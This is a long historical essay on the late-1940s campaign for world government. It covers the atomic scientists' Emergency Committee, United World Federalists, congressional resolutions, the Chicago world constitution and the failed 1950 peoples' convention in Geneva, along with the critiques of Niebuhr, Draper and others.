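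The signatories were not free to say anything else. Vavilov was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and his brother Nikolai, a famous geneticist, had starved to death in one of Stalin's prisons in 1943 (Kojevnikov 2019, *President of Stalin's Academy*). Still, their last argument was strong. A federation of the United States, its allies and most of the world's industry, with a single army and atomic bombs, would have looked to Moscow very much like a military alliance, whatever its founders intended.

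Einstein's reply appeared in the *Bulletin* in February 1948. He conceded that Soviet distrust was understandable, because Western powers had intervened against the Soviet state in its early years, and that capitalism caused serious harm. But he denied that capitalism was the cause of all war, and warned that socialism could also put dangerous power in the hands of a few officials. He pointed out that the four condemned anarchy in economic life while defending it between nations, where unlimited sovereignty left every country free to go to war. He wrote that avoiding total destruction had to come before every other aim.

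This was a good answer to the claim that sovereignty was worth keeping for its own sake, but it did not settle who would control the new government. A Soviet citizen could fully agree about the danger of war and still expect to be outvoted in that government.

Einstein's message did not reach people in the Soviet bloc easily. In August 1948 he denied that a text Polish organisers had issued in his name at a congress of intellectuals was authentic. The version he had released at Princeton stressed the need for an organisation above national sovereignty, while the Polish text was mostly generalities, according to Papers Past's *Einstein Questions Warsaw Report*.

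Szilard wrote an open letter to Stalin, suggesting that he broadcast regularly to the American people about how the two countries could settle their differences, and let the American president address the Soviet people in return. An American law of 1799 restricts private citizens from dealing with foreign governments in disputes with the United States, so Szilard asked the Attorney General for permission to send the letter. The government refused, and the *Bulletin* published it in December 1947. Szilard agreed that its chances were very small, but said that only a miracle could now prevent another war. He had at least identified a gap in the campaign, which could press the American government through its voters but had no electoral means of influencing Stalin.

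### Political innocence

George Kennan, the diplomat who became the best-known advocate of containing Soviet power, met atomic scientists in California during a speaking tour in the summer of 1946. He reported that they were as politically innocent as small children and seemed to think all would be well if they could only explain the bomb to Soviet scientists.

This criticism was fair to some of the scientists. They were used to settling disagreements by showing one another the evidence, and thought governments might do the same, even though Soviet physicists already understood the bomb and were building one. The criticism was less fair to Bohr and Franck, who had predicted an arms race before most politicians had thought about it.

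Oppenheimer, who had done more than any other scientist to design the proposed international agency, had become as pessimistic as Kennan. Early in 1947, about the time of Einstein's appeal for a million dollars, he went to see Frederick Osborn, who had taken over the American side of the UN talks from Baruch's team, and advised him to end the talks. He no longer believed that the Soviet government would open its country to an international agency, and he feared that if the talks dragged on, the United States might accept an agreement with inadequate controls. Osborn described the conversation at a hearing in 1954. The United States nevertheless stayed in the talks until 1949.

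### The fight over civilian control

The scientists won their clearest victory on a domestic question. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run American atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer supported it at first, but many younger scientists were furious. They went to Washington, testified, briefed journalists and helped Senator Brien McMahon promote an alternative. The resulting Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put a civilian commission in charge.

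The campaign for the McMahon bill took up much of the movement's energy while the United States was working out its international proposals, but it also gave the scientists their organisation, their contacts in Congress and their reputation. The law they had fought for was a poor basis for international control. In its final form, it prohibited the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed, and it allowed the death penalty for some disclosures of secrets. Baruch's delegation could not have released the information it was offering without going back to Congress.

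### Investigations and the end of the committee

The government was also beginning to investigate the scientists. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities called Edward Condon, a physicist who had supported the Emergency Committee, one of the weakest links in atomic security. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that summer. The FBI collected material on Einstein and tried to connect him with Soviet espionage. In April 1949 *Life* magazine printed photographs of fifty supposed "Dupes and Fellow Travelers" of communism, including Einstein and Morrison, according to an article republished by TRANSCEND. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954.

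A physicist who needed a clearance to keep a job now had a good reason to stay away from political meetings. The investigations helped to shrink the movement, but they do not explain why it failed to get international control, because most of these cases came after the end of 1946, when the UN talks had already deadlocked over the veto.

By the end of 1948 the Emergency Committee had concluded that educating the world about atomic energy was a long task that an emergency organisation could not do. It became inactive over the next few years, though Einstein went on campaigning. In February 1950, after Truman had decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, Einstein called again on television for a government above nations. The trustees dissolved the committee in 1951. Its remaining money went to the *Bulletin*, although Einstein and Szilard had wanted to give it to the Quakers because Einstein thought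 the *Bulletin* had become merely a source of neutral information.

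## United World Federalists and the attempt to win over the United States

Einstein was the best-known American supporter of world government, but most of the people who ran the campaign for it were lawyers, editors and young veterans of the war. Their organisation, United World Federalists, wanted a federal world government with only the powers needed to prevent war. It concentrated on persuading Congress to make this the aim of American foreign policy.

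### The case against treaties

Many of these campaigners had read *The Anatomy of Peace*, a 1945 bestseller by the Hungarian-born publisher Emery Reves. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review*, Reves argued that groups with unrestricted sovereign power always go to war, and stop once they transfer that power to a larger unit. He applied this to tribes, cities and churches as well as nations. Federalists liked to cite England and Scotland, which had fought each other until one government ruled both.

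The Spectator (1947) summarised the reasoning behind this view. A state settles conflicts of interest within its borders by law, but in dealing with other countries it obeys no law and follows its own interest. This had been tolerable when countries were largely self-sufficient and had little contact, but modern industry had forced them together.

A treaty does not change this, because the states that sign it stay armed and each judges its own compliance. Cord Meyer, the first president of United World Federalists, added that even peaceful states would drift towards war. In *Peace or Anarchy* (1947) he compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two men who hear that they are sworn to kill each other. Neither may believe it at first, but both take precautions, which convince each man that the story is true. Meyer was 27 and had lost an eye to a Japanese grenade on Guam, according to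 Time's *In a Drawing Room*. He had attended the San Francisco conference as an aide to an American delegate, and left thinking that the veto had made the United Nations almost powerless.

The federalists took their remedy from American history. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that joined the thirteen states before 1787, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not make them provide either. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that the basic mistake was making laws for states instead of for the people in them. Coercing a state takes an army, while a court can simply have a person arrested. Baratta's history of the movement, *The Politics of World Federation* (2004), explains that federalists saw the same mistake in the UN Charter.

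In *World Government*, Thomas Finletter (1948), a lawyer who had worked in the State Department, described how a world government would enforce the law against individuals instead of states. In 1948 Greece was complaining that armed men were crossing its northern border. Under Finletter's proposal, a world court would identify the men and order their arrest, without any action against Albania or Yugoslavia. UN officers would also arrest anyone who made atomic bombs in New Mexico, and the accused would get a fair trial.

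Finletter assumed that the accused could not resist, because every nation would already have disarmed and the UN force would be stronger than any likely combination of them. Otherwise, the UN could have arrested the manager of a Soviet bomb plant only with Stalin's permission. Even a disarmed Soviet Union would have kept forces for internal order, and its secret police had hundreds of thousands of armed troops for that purpose. Arresting individuals could therefore replace war only after the world government had become stronger than their states.

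### Which powers it would need

Finletter dismissed a world government with full powers over trade, tariffs and immigration as hopeless for the foreseeable future. Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer who had advised officials in the Roosevelt administration, also argued that nations would at first accept a world government only if its powers were minimal. Federalists who agreed with Clark were called minimalists. Maximalists wanted a world government to pursue economic and social justice as well, and some warned that one with only security powers would be a world police state.

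The minimalists differed over details, but the powers they proposed were roughly these:

- **Arms.** Nations would keep only the weapons they needed for order at home.
- **Police.** The United Nations would have its own force, stronger than any national one.
- **Inspection and atomic energy.** World inspectors could enter any country, and the world government would manage dangerous atomic work itself.
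- **Courts.** Judges could try individuals for breaking world law.
- **Revenue.** The government would tax people directly, so that no state could starve it of money as the American states had starved their Congress.

In a speech reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Meyer Sees a Political Union Of World in Our Generation* (1949), Meyer listed direct taxation among five essential powers. He also wanted to replace the Security Council with a cabinet that had no veto, and to end the rule that gave every nation one vote in the Assembly.

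The power to settle disputes was the hardest to limit. Meyer wanted the United Nations to arbitrate disputes and enforce its decisions. A more cautious 1953 draft by Clark and the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn would have made the world court's authority compulsory only for legal disputes, according to Lent (1955), in *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy*. A separate tribunal could only make recommendations on other disputes. A country with a political grievance, such as a border it considered unjust, could no longer have gone to war over it, and no court could have changed the border. But few countries would have regarded a world government's powers as limited if it could redraw borders.

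### What the Baruch Plan lacked

Finletter called Baruch's speech the high-water mark of the United Nations. As Finletter read it, Baruch had accepted the Acheson–Lilienthal Report only on condition that the United Nations could enforce a law against war, but had spoken in general terms and had not said who would carry out the punishments. The Charter provided for a UN force, but Finletter saw no serious effort to create one. The federalists proposed to supply what was missing: a force, a court with jurisdiction over individuals, and national disarmament so that the force could win.

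They also thought it was a mistake to control only one kind of weapon. Finletter had just chaired an air policy commission for Truman, which concluded that the United States could not safely assume that other nations would lack atomic bombs in quantity after the end of 1952. He was just as worried about long-range missiles and about germ weapons, which enemy agents could release in city subways. An agency that owned the world's uranium could have done nothing about either. After the Soviet test, Meyer supported renewed efforts at atomic control but said such control was too weak to be the only hope of peace.

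Both criticisms were reasonable, but the federalists' plan was even harder to negotiate than Baruch's because, like Einstein's, it required Stalin to give up his army.

### From Asheville to Madison Square Garden

In February 1947, 327 delegates from several federalist groups met in Asheville, North Carolina (Flax, *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation*). Five groups merged there to form United World Federalists: Americans United for World Government, World Federalists, Student Federalists, and smaller bodies from Massachusetts and Georgia. The new organisation was minimalist from the start, and its full name ended with "Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War". Its founders hoped to build an "irresistible political force" that would push politicians towards federation (Yoder, *The United World Federalists*).

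The organisation grew quickly for two years. The figures below come from Yoder, except for the peak, which is Baratta's.

| Date | Members | Local chapters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1947, in the merging groups | About 18,000 | |
| November 1948 | | 600 |
| 1949 | 45,000, with a peak of 47,000 | 720 |
| 1951 | About 40,000 | |
| 1956 | About 17,000 | |

Membership peaked at 47,000, or about one American in 3,000, though later writers often round the figure up to 50,000 and one chapter head remembered 60,000. But the members were unusually well connected. Norman Cousins, for example, edited the *Saturday Review of Literature* and filled its editorial page with arguments for world government. In November 1948 Meyer announced that the organisation would spend $550,000 on expansion, aiming to have a chapter in every community. In June 1949, 8,000 people came to a rally at Madison Square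 Garden in New York, where Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas was the main speaker.

### What Americans said they would accept

In a 1947 Gallup poll, 56 per cent agreed that "the UN should be strengthened to make it a world government" (Daley, in *HG Wells and the War to End War*). Federalists have cited the figure ever since as proof that the public supported them.

A Gallup poll from the previous year is more informative because its question involved a large sacrifice. Gallup asked whether the United States should take part in abolishing national armed forces and leaving an international police force to keep the peace. Yoder reports that 52 per cent were in favour, 24 per cent against and 22 per cent undecided. In 1948 Meyer cited a Roper poll in which 63 per cent wanted the United States to take the lead in turning the United Nations into a strong federation.

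These results are hard to reconcile with the polls in which large majorities wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb and continue making more. Unless opinion changed sharply between polls, many people wanted both a world police force and an American lead in atomic weapons. They were probably imagining a police force that would restrain other countries.

Time's *International Police* similarly argued that people endorsed the single proposal of a world police force without considering what else it required. A force that could keep the peace would need a government behind it with the power to tax and jail people. The article listed some of the powers in the American Constitution, asked readers to imagine a world government with the same powers, and concluded that the average citizen was far from ready for one.

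The federalists also won referendums. Connecticut voters backed their position in November 1948 by 130,548 to 11,467, and Massachusetts voters had earlier done so by about nine to one. But only about a sixth as many people voted on the Connecticut question as voted for president that day, and a yes vote did not require anyone to pay a tax or give up a weapon.

### Resolutions in the states and in Congress

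Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer, lobbied state legislatures almost alone. He persuaded his own state to pass a resolution for world federation in 1941, before the United States entered the war, and by 1948 he had persuaded sixteen states. The final number is uncertain. Flax counts 23 states and Daley counts 30, while *JFK, One World or None and "A New Effort to Achieve World Law"* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) gives more than half of the 48 between 1941 and 1951. All three writers campaigned for world federation, and the higher counts may include resolutions that others would exclude. Sixteen is the safest figure for 1948, and "more than twenty" is probably safe for the whole period.

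The main proposal in Congress was House Concurrent Resolution 64 of June 1949. The resolution would have made it "a fundamental objective" of American foreign policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation open to all nations, with "defined and limited powers adequate ..." and the authority to make and enforce world law. A concurrent resolution expresses the opinion of Congress and does not have the force of law. This one set no date and did not mention taxes, armies or the veto.

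Supporters came from both parties. House sponsors included John F. Kennedy, Gerald Ford, Jacob Javits and Christian Herter, and Senate sponsors included Hubert Humphrey. Baratta counts 111 representatives, while Wofford and Daley count 91 representatives and 21 senators. The counts may differ partly because House rules did not then let members add their names to a colleague's bill. They had to introduce matching ones, as Chet Holifield of California did with a resolution listed in the Congressional Record (1949), so the total depends on which resolutions one counts, and when.

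The House Foreign Affairs Committee held hearings on 12 and 13 October 1949 (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation*, 1950), less than three weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test. A Senate subcommittee considered several rival plans together in hearings from 2 to 20 February 1950 (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Revision of United Nations charter*, 1950).

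James Warburg, a banker's son and writer on foreign affairs, put the federalist case to the senators bluntly. He said the world would get a single government whether Americans liked it or not, and the only question was whether it would come by consent or by conquest. Yet the resolution he asked for was modest, and he admitted that it would not "overcome the Russian obstacle", according to the United States Senate's *Revision of the United Nations Charter* (2022), a reprint of his testimony. He argued that it would give the United States a goal it could share with people outside the Soviet bloc, who until then had heard only that they should help to stop Russia.

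John Hickerson, an Assistant Secretary of State, replied by asking whether Americans would accept common citizenship, currency, taxes and living standards, and whether they would agree to be a minority in the federation's parliament, Time reported. He said the country was already moving towards closer ties as fast as it practically could, through the Atlantic alliance, Marshall Plan aid and the United Nations. A federation, he said, might bring weakness and internal division.

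Some of these questions were unfair to United World Federalists, which was not asking for a common currency or standard of living. They applied better to the Atlantic Union Committee, which wanted a full political, military and economic union of seven Western democracies. The question about being a minority applied to both. Clark and Sohn later worked out a scheme for a body of 625 representatives that could pass laws on American weapons, with seats weighted by population, wealth, education and traditional power. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and India would each have had 30 seats, less than 5 per cent of the total.

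The senators grew more sceptical as the hearings went on. They limited witnesses to five minutes and indicated that they would settle for a statement of support for the United Nations as it was. Congress never passed the federation resolution. United World Federalists also tried and failed that year to amend the American Constitution so that the country could join a world federation.

### Government or community first?

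Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian who wrote widely on politics, was the most influential critic of the federalists' theory. Niebuhr (1942) had divided people planning for the postwar world into idealists, who wanted a single world government, and realists, who doubted that anyone could create one. He returned to the subject in "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949.

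Niebuhr argued that the need for a world government did not show that one was possible. He thought most people obey laws because they already feel part of a community with the people who made them, and the police deal with the few who disobey. A constitution can give a community institutions, but it has only limited power to create the community itself. Niebuhr accepted that fear of atomic war gave all nations a common interest. But although groups had often united out of fear of a common enemy, he knew of none that had united because they feared each other.

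The federalists replied that Americans had done much the same thing in 1787. The thirteen states guarded their rights jealously and had quarrelled over trade and borders. Many of their citizens felt more loyal to Virginia or Massachusetts than to the United States, and the common government helped to turn them into one people. Alan Cranston, who succeeded Meyer as president of United World Federalists in 1949, thought Niebuhr's side had misunderstood the purpose of government. He argued that people who get on well hardly need it, and that people set it up because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully. Chester Bowles, another leading federalist, said that the purpose of a world government was to keep Russia and America apart, not to bring them together.

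The example of 1787 does not support the federalists very well. The thirteen states had a common language and similar laws, had just fought a war on the same side, and already had a congress. Hamilton had defended the Constitution as a compromise among the "dissimilar interests and inclinations" of the states. Fagley (2021) cited him in *World Government vs. World Community*, an essay from the early years of the United Nations that a magazine has since republished, and argued that plans for turning the United Nations quickly into a government ignored such differences. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. argued that American unity owed less to the Constitution than to the Civil War. By 1861, eleven states had left the Union and raised an army despite seventy years of common government.

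Frederick Schuman, a political scientist who favoured world government, argued instead that building a community first would take too long. He quoted Lloyd George's remark that nothing is more dangerous than trying to "leap a chasm in two jumps". While the community grew, he argued, nations would go on arming, and a war might destroy it before it could support a government. Schuman was right that waiting was dangerous, but this does not show that a world government could be created without a community to support it, which was what Niebuhr doubted.

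Cranston and Bowles did weaken one part of Niebuhr's case. A limited government would have required Russians and Americans each to believe that the other would obey a court order to disarm, but not to share a religion, an economic system or much affection. The two governments could not agree on when inspectors should arrive, and the federalists had no good explanation of how that belief would develop between them.

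### Going ahead without Moscow

Hal Draper, an American socialist hostile to Stalin, thought the federalists' plan depended on an impossible request. In *World Government*, Draper (1949) wrote that they wanted Stalin to give up control of his armed forces, let foreign inspectors examine the whole Soviet economy, and allow foreign officials to arrest Soviet citizens. The federalists also argued that a world government would spread free discussion and democratic ideas. Draper replied that the Soviet rulers could not survive this and would therefore refuse.

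His objection was more serious than the Soviet complaint about being outvoted, which a clever system of representation might have resolved. No voting system could have protected a dictatorship from inspectors and judges it did not control.

United World Federalists admitted in a pamphlet that Russia had shown no interest. Moscow radio called Meyer "the fig leaf of American imperialism". Meyer answered that nobody could tell whether Soviet policy was aggressive or defensive until the United States made a genuine offer. This was a sound argument for making the offer, because even a refusal would have been informative. But it gave no reason to expect Moscow to accept, and it left open what the federalists would do if Moscow refused.

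The United World Federalists disagreed from the beginning about whether to form a federation without the Soviet Union. At its first General Assembly, in 1947, the organisation dissociated itself from anyone who wanted to exclude the Soviet Union or who would welcome its refusal to join. Clark wrote that a federation without Russia would be as likely to bring on a war as to prevent one. But Finletter told an audience at Dartmouth College that if the United States took the lead, Russia might not dare to stay out. If it did stay out, the West would at least be united, and "perhaps it might have to fight it out with the Russians", though he did not expect this.

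Other people wanted to start with the democracies. Clarence Streit had proposed a union of democracies in *Union Now* in 1939, and the Atlantic Union Committee revived the idea ten years later. In *Time for Union of the Free*, Urey (1948) judged the Baruch negotiations a failure and called for a union that would not wait for the Soviet Union. Such a union was easier to imagine because its members would have had similar institutions and a common enemy, the conditions Niebuhr thought important, but it was also much closer to a military alliance. Even so, the State Department opposed the Atlantic proposal in Congress from 1949 until 1959, according to Freedom & Union's *Herter Gives the Green Light to Resolution for Convention* (1959). American officials were thus unwilling to discuss a merger even with Britain and Canada.

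United World Federalists reaffirmed in 1950 that membership should be universal, but in 1951 it endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union could not or would not take part. Draper had noticed this fallback in the group's literature two years earlier. He observed that the federalists made a convincing argument that a federation without Russia would not bring peace, then dropped it as soon as they discussed a Russian refusal.

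Clark and Sohn tried to avoid the choice by changing the rule for ratification. Under their 1953 draft, the revised Charter would come into force when four-fifths of the world's nations had ratified it, provided that they contained five-sixths of the world's people. Every nation would then be a member, and none could withdraw. The model was the Philadelphia convention, which had let nine of the thirteen states bring the Constitution into force although the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen to agree. The Soviet Union had about 7 per cent of the world's population, so it could not have blocked the change alone, but it could have together with China. The ratification rule could not, however, have made a nuclear power accept a government it had voted against.

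### The collapse

In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and before the end of the year American soldiers were fighting Chinese troops. The war made it much harder to defend a plan to give China and the Soviet Union seats in a government that would control American weapons. Senators had already lost interest in the resolution in February, so the war did not cause its defeat in Congress. The organisation still had about 40,000 members in 1951.

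The accusations of disloyalty had also begun before the Korean War. At the February hearings, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and several patriotic societies told the senators that United World Federalists was subversive. That year the pamphleteer Joseph Kamp published *We Must Abolish These United States*, which listed members of Congress who had supported federalist proposals. In 1952 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funds for any organisation that promoted world government or world citizenship. The ban was aimed mainly at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. In 1953 a California teacher won more than $50,000 in damages after a radio broadcast called her a communist because she belonged to United World Federalists, but most members had no such vindication.

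One by one, state legislatures withdrew their resolutions. The Virginia Senate explained that world government would "entail the surrender of national sovereignty". The federalists had proposed this all along, at least for armaments, but the legislators had apparently not understood that when they first voted. The resolutions were easy to pass and to withdraw because they committed nobody to anything.

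The leaders mostly responded by defending their patriotism. Cranston said the organisation barred communists. When an American Legion official attacked Cousins after a performance in Hagerstown, Maryland, of a play about world government, Cousins replied that his "real flag" was the American one. He added that he had once given an anti-communist speech at the State Department's request.

Meyer, who had already given up the presidency, resigned his remaining positions in 1951 to join the CIA, a job the organisation's newsletter called a government post. Finletter had become Secretary of the Air Force the year before, and so was responsible for the bombers that carried American atomic weapons. When the Veterans of Foreign Wars objected to his federalist past, Truman defended him by saying that everybody had joined some organisation they later wished they hadn't.

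Yoder blames the collapse largely on this defensiveness. He argues that the federalists had told Americans that nationalism was the danger, then tried to prove themselves better nationalists than their accusers. Cousins later said that the organisation had been strongest when its message was purest. A bolder defence might have kept some of the 23,000 members who left between 1951 and 1956, but it would not have overcome the Soviet refusal or answered Hickerson's question about becoming a minority.

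## World constitutions and conventions called without governments

United World Federalists tried to persuade Congress to act. Other federalists expected that no government would ever vote away its own power, so they proposed to bypass governments by writing a world constitution themselves or by holding elections for a world convention that no state had called.

### The Chicago constitution

In November 1945 Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, and Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian-born professor of literature, formed the Committee to Frame a World Constitution. Its eleven members, almost all academics, published their text in March 1948. Borgese called such a document a "proposal to history", so he probably did not expect anyone to adopt it soon.

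Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues (1948), in *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, described a federal republic whose legislature the world's voters would choose in three steps:

1. Voters elect a Federal Convention, with one delegate for each million people. In 1950 this would have meant about 2,500 delegates. They meet for thirty days every third year.
2. The delegates divide into nine regional groups, such as India, the Russian area, or the United States and its close relations. Each group nominates 27 people from its own region for a World Council.
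3. The whole Convention picks nine people from each list. It adds eighteen more from candidates whom worldwide organisations have put forward, which makes a Council of 99.

The nine regions had equal numbers of seats but very unequal populations. The region of China, Japan and Korea had more than four times as many people as the United States. But Americans would have made up only about 150 of the 2,500 delegates, so delegates from other continents would have had a large say in which nine of the 27 American nominees sat on the Council.

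A Chamber of Guardians would have had sole command of the republic's armed forces. It would have consisted of the world president and six Council members elected jointly by the Council and the highest court. No serving officer could join, and no region could have more than two of the seven votes. The Guardians would also have set the limits on national forces, and could have kept their strategic decisions secret.

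Under the Chicago draft, if the Guardians expected a revolt in some region, any Guardian from there would lose his seat unless the others unanimously decided to keep him. Baruch had wanted to take away a violator's veto, but under this draft a Soviet Guardian could have lost his vote as well, while his colleagues were deciding whether to use force against his country.

The president would also have been chief justice and appointed the judges of the highest court, subject to a Council veto. Hutchins and colleagues limited him to one six-year term and barred two presidents in a row from the same region. This still gave one person a lot of power, especially as the republic could suspend freedom of speech and travel in an emergency.

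Many of the republic's powers had little to do with stopping armies. It could:

- levy taxes, issue money and run a World Bank;
- approve or reject national laws on immigration;
- decide on changes to borders, and govern territories it thought not yet ready for self-government;
- buy out monopolies that operated across borders;
- help poor countries to pay for schools and social security.

The draft declared earth, water, air and energy to be the common property of mankind, and subordinated owners' rights to the common good. It would also have voided American segregation laws and Soviet censorship, because it overrode any national law that discriminated by race, restricted the press or denied other nations equal access to raw materials.

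### Minimalists and maximalists

The Chicago draft was the fullest statement of the maximalist position. Minimalists such as Clark were willing to add powers later, by amendment, once people trusted the federation. According to *The Politics of World Federation*, Borgese feared that the minimalists' version would be a police state. He believed that injustice caused the crisis and that the federation therefore needed the power to correct it from the start.

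Borgese's objection is clearest in the case of a colony. Indonesians fought the Netherlands for independence from 1945 to 1949, and the Dutch called their campaigns there "police actions". The minimalists would have let each nation keep the weapons it needed for order at home. If the world government had counted Indonesia as Dutch territory, its police would have disarmed the Indonesians and left the Dutch with enough troops to hold the islands, so the peace would have protected whoever held territory when it began.

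A minimal world government would also have left the distribution of wealth much as it was. It would have forbidden poor countries to take land or resources by force, while rich countries kept their tariffs, immigration controls and investments abroad. India might reasonably have asked what it would get in return for giving up its army. The minimalists could answer that India would be safe from atomic war and could spend its arms budget on food.

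The argument was less clear for the Soviet Union. Soviet writers had already called world government a tool of American capitalism, and a world government that protected existing property would have confirmed their view. But a minimal government would have left the planned economy alone. The Chicago draft's economic planning and public ownership of some monopolies might have appealed to communists, but the draft also included a free press and world courts that could strike down Soviet laws. Stalin would have found those provisions much harder to accept than anything in Clark's version.

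The maximalists' proposals also frightened people in rich countries. If a world parliament could tax Americans and rule on their immigration laws, Americans would care a great deal about who held its majority.

### Who would have had the votes

The table assumes that only five countries had joined. It uses rough 1950 populations and later estimates of each country's economic output. The last column uses the seats Clark and Sohn eventually proposed, 30 each for the four largest countries and 16 for Britain.

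| Country | Population (millions) | Votes by population | One vote per state | Votes by output | Clark and Sohn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 550 | 43% | 20% | 9% | 22% |
| India | 360 | 28% | 20% | 8% | 22% |
| Soviet Union | 180 | 14% | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| United States | 150 | 12% | 20% | 52% | 22% |
| Britain | 50 | 4% | 20% | 13% | 12% |

(Percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding.)

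With votes by population, China could pass any law if India, the Soviet Union or the United States agreed, and Britain's votes would never change a result. With votes by output, the United States could decide everything alone. With either one vote per state or Clark and Sohn's weights, any three countries would make a majority, so in this small group Britain's 12 per cent under those weights would count as much as China's 22 per cent.

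No country could have dominated a full world assembly in this way. China had about 22 per cent of the world's people, and the United States produced about 27 per cent of world output. But the choice of rule would have decided whether Asia or the West had more influence.

The General Assembly gave each state one vote, which favoured small countries. National Guardian (1950), an American left-wing weekly, printed a calculation that a Cuban had the voting power of 28 Americans or more than 60 Chinese. Henry Usborne, a Labour member of the British Parliament, complained in July 1950 that twenty Latin American republics had 7 per cent of the population of the United Nations and 40 per cent of the votes (Hansard (1950)). The 40 per cent figure was right for the original membership of 51. There were 59 members when he spoke, and the republics had about a third of the votes, still far more than their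 share of the population.

In the same debate James Pitman, a Conservative who supported world government, said there was no hope of Europeans accepting seats allocated by population, because the "have nots" of Africa and Asia enormously outnumbered them. He wanted an authority made up largely of Europeans. Richard Crossman, a Labour member, asked whether the "coloured peoples" would then believe that Britain meant what it said about equality. Pitman answered that Asians and Africans must freely agree to protect the people who had most, but he did not explain why they would.

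Rich and poor countries might each have accepted a strong world government that they controlled. Control would have mattered less in a weak government, but poor countries would also have had less reason to join one. The federalists never found a combination of powers and seats that both sides had said they would accept.

### Montreux and the peoples' convention

In August 1947 more than 300 people from 24 countries met at Montreux in Switzerland to found the World Movement for World Federal Government. The largest delegations came from Britain, France and the United States. The World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947) called for a government open to all nations that would have its own armed forces, raise its own taxes, and own and control atomic development. Its powers would be those that "relate to the world affairs", a phrase that both minimalists and maximalists could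 accept.

The declaration recommended that federalists press their governments to turn the United Nations into a federation and, at the same time, prepare an unofficial constituent assembly to meet by 1950 and write a world constitution. The movement had about 151,000 members by that year. Nearly a third of them belonged to United World Federalists, which preferred pressing governments to reform the United Nations.

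Usborne led the campaign for the second. He ran a firm that made heating equipment and had won his Birmingham seat in 1945. In his first speech to Parliament he admitted that world government was "fantastic and Utopian", but said it was no more fantastic than the atomic age (Explore the Past's *Henry Usborne’s Prescription for World Peace* (2022)). He worked with Edith Wynner of the Campaign for World Government, which the Hungarian pacifist Rosika Schwimmer and Lola Maverick Lloyd had founded in New York in 1937 (Explore the Past's *Henry Usborne* (2018)).

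Under their plan, each country would elect one delegate per million people to a convention in Geneva in 1950. Where governments would not help, volunteers would run the vote. Their model was the Peace Ballot of 1935, an unofficial poll in which more than 11 million British people gave their views on the League of Nations.

The American version came from Fyke Farmer, a lawyer in Nashville. His *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950* gave the United States 131 delegates, three of them from Tennessee. He drafted a model bill that each state legislature could pass to hold the election with its ordinary polling stations and officials. Members of Congress and federal officials could not stand, because Farmer thought their jobs tied them to national policy. To pay for the convention, the organisers would sell bonds redeemable in the new world currency after it was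 created.

Farmer sent the plan to Truman in June 1948, and wrote to both Truman and Stalin asking for their support. Stalin's consent mattered because the Soviet Union was entitled to about 180 delegates, and nobody could hold a free election there, official or unofficial, without his permission.

### Garry Davis

The best-known protest was by Garry Davis, a young American actor who had flown bombers over Germany. Without waiting for an election, he renounced his citizenship at the United States embassy in Paris in May 1948 and declared himself a citizen of the world. That September he camped at the Palais de Chaillot, which France had made international territory while the General Assembly met there, until the police removed him.

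On 19 November Davis interrupted the Assembly from the public gallery to demand a world government. Guards removed him, and a supporter continued the speech. The writer Albert Camus spoke up for him, and in December thousands came to hear Davis at an indoor stadium in Paris. Davis then opened a register of world citizens, which hundreds of thousands of people signed.

Davis had shown that the idea could attract a crowd in Europe. But signing his register did not entitle anyone to cross a border, and he could stay in France only as long as the French government let him. He spent much of the rest of his life in disputes with immigration officers.

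### Tennessee and Geneva

Tennessee passed an election law for the convention and elected its three delegates in 1950. No other American state did so, which left 128 of Farmer's 131 seats empty.

The Korean War, which began in June while the organisers were still preparing, took away most of their support. On 28 July, a few months before the unofficial convention was due to meet, its chief advocate, Usborne, asked the House of Commons to back an official one. Governments would call this peoples' assembly either within the rules for revising the UN Charter or outside them, and Usborne wanted the prime ministers of India and Pakistan to sponsor it.

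Ernest Davies, the junior minister who replied, called world government a target "for tomorrow, and not for tonight", and said it could come only through the free consent of nations.

The convention met in Geneva at the end of December. Its sponsors included Einstein and the novelists Thomas Mann and John Steinbeck, but very few attendees had been elected in any kind of vote. They produced no constitution that any country ratified. *The Politics of World Federation* concludes that Usborne's effort failed.

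### Turning a vote into law

Even if the plan had worked and 2,500 elected delegates had voted in Geneva to abolish national armies, American bomber crews would still have taken orders from Truman, and Soviet troops from Stalin. The convention would have had no courts, police or tax collectors. Its constitution could have become law only if the people who ran those services in each country started to obey it, and they worked for the governments the convention was meant to bypass.

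Farmer argued that all political authority comes from the people, so the people could create a new government without asking the old ones. Federalists often cited the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which had replaced the American government instead of amending its rules. But that convention had relied on existing governments. State legislatures chose the delegates, Congress sent their text to the states, and the states organised the ratifying conventions.

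Farmer relied on governments at almost every step. His bill depended on state legislatures to hold the elections and pay the delegates. Congress would then call a convention to ratify the constitution, which would have "no legal effect or validity" in the United States until the convention ratified it. The Montreux declaration also promised to submit the result to governments and parliaments as well as to the peoples.

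His better answer was that elections in many countries would create moral pressure that officials could not resist for ever. According to *The Politics of World Federation*, most supporters of the convention also saw it as a way to educate the public and push governments towards reforming the United Nations. Usborne likewise described his proposed assembly as an advisory "Select Committee of Mankind".

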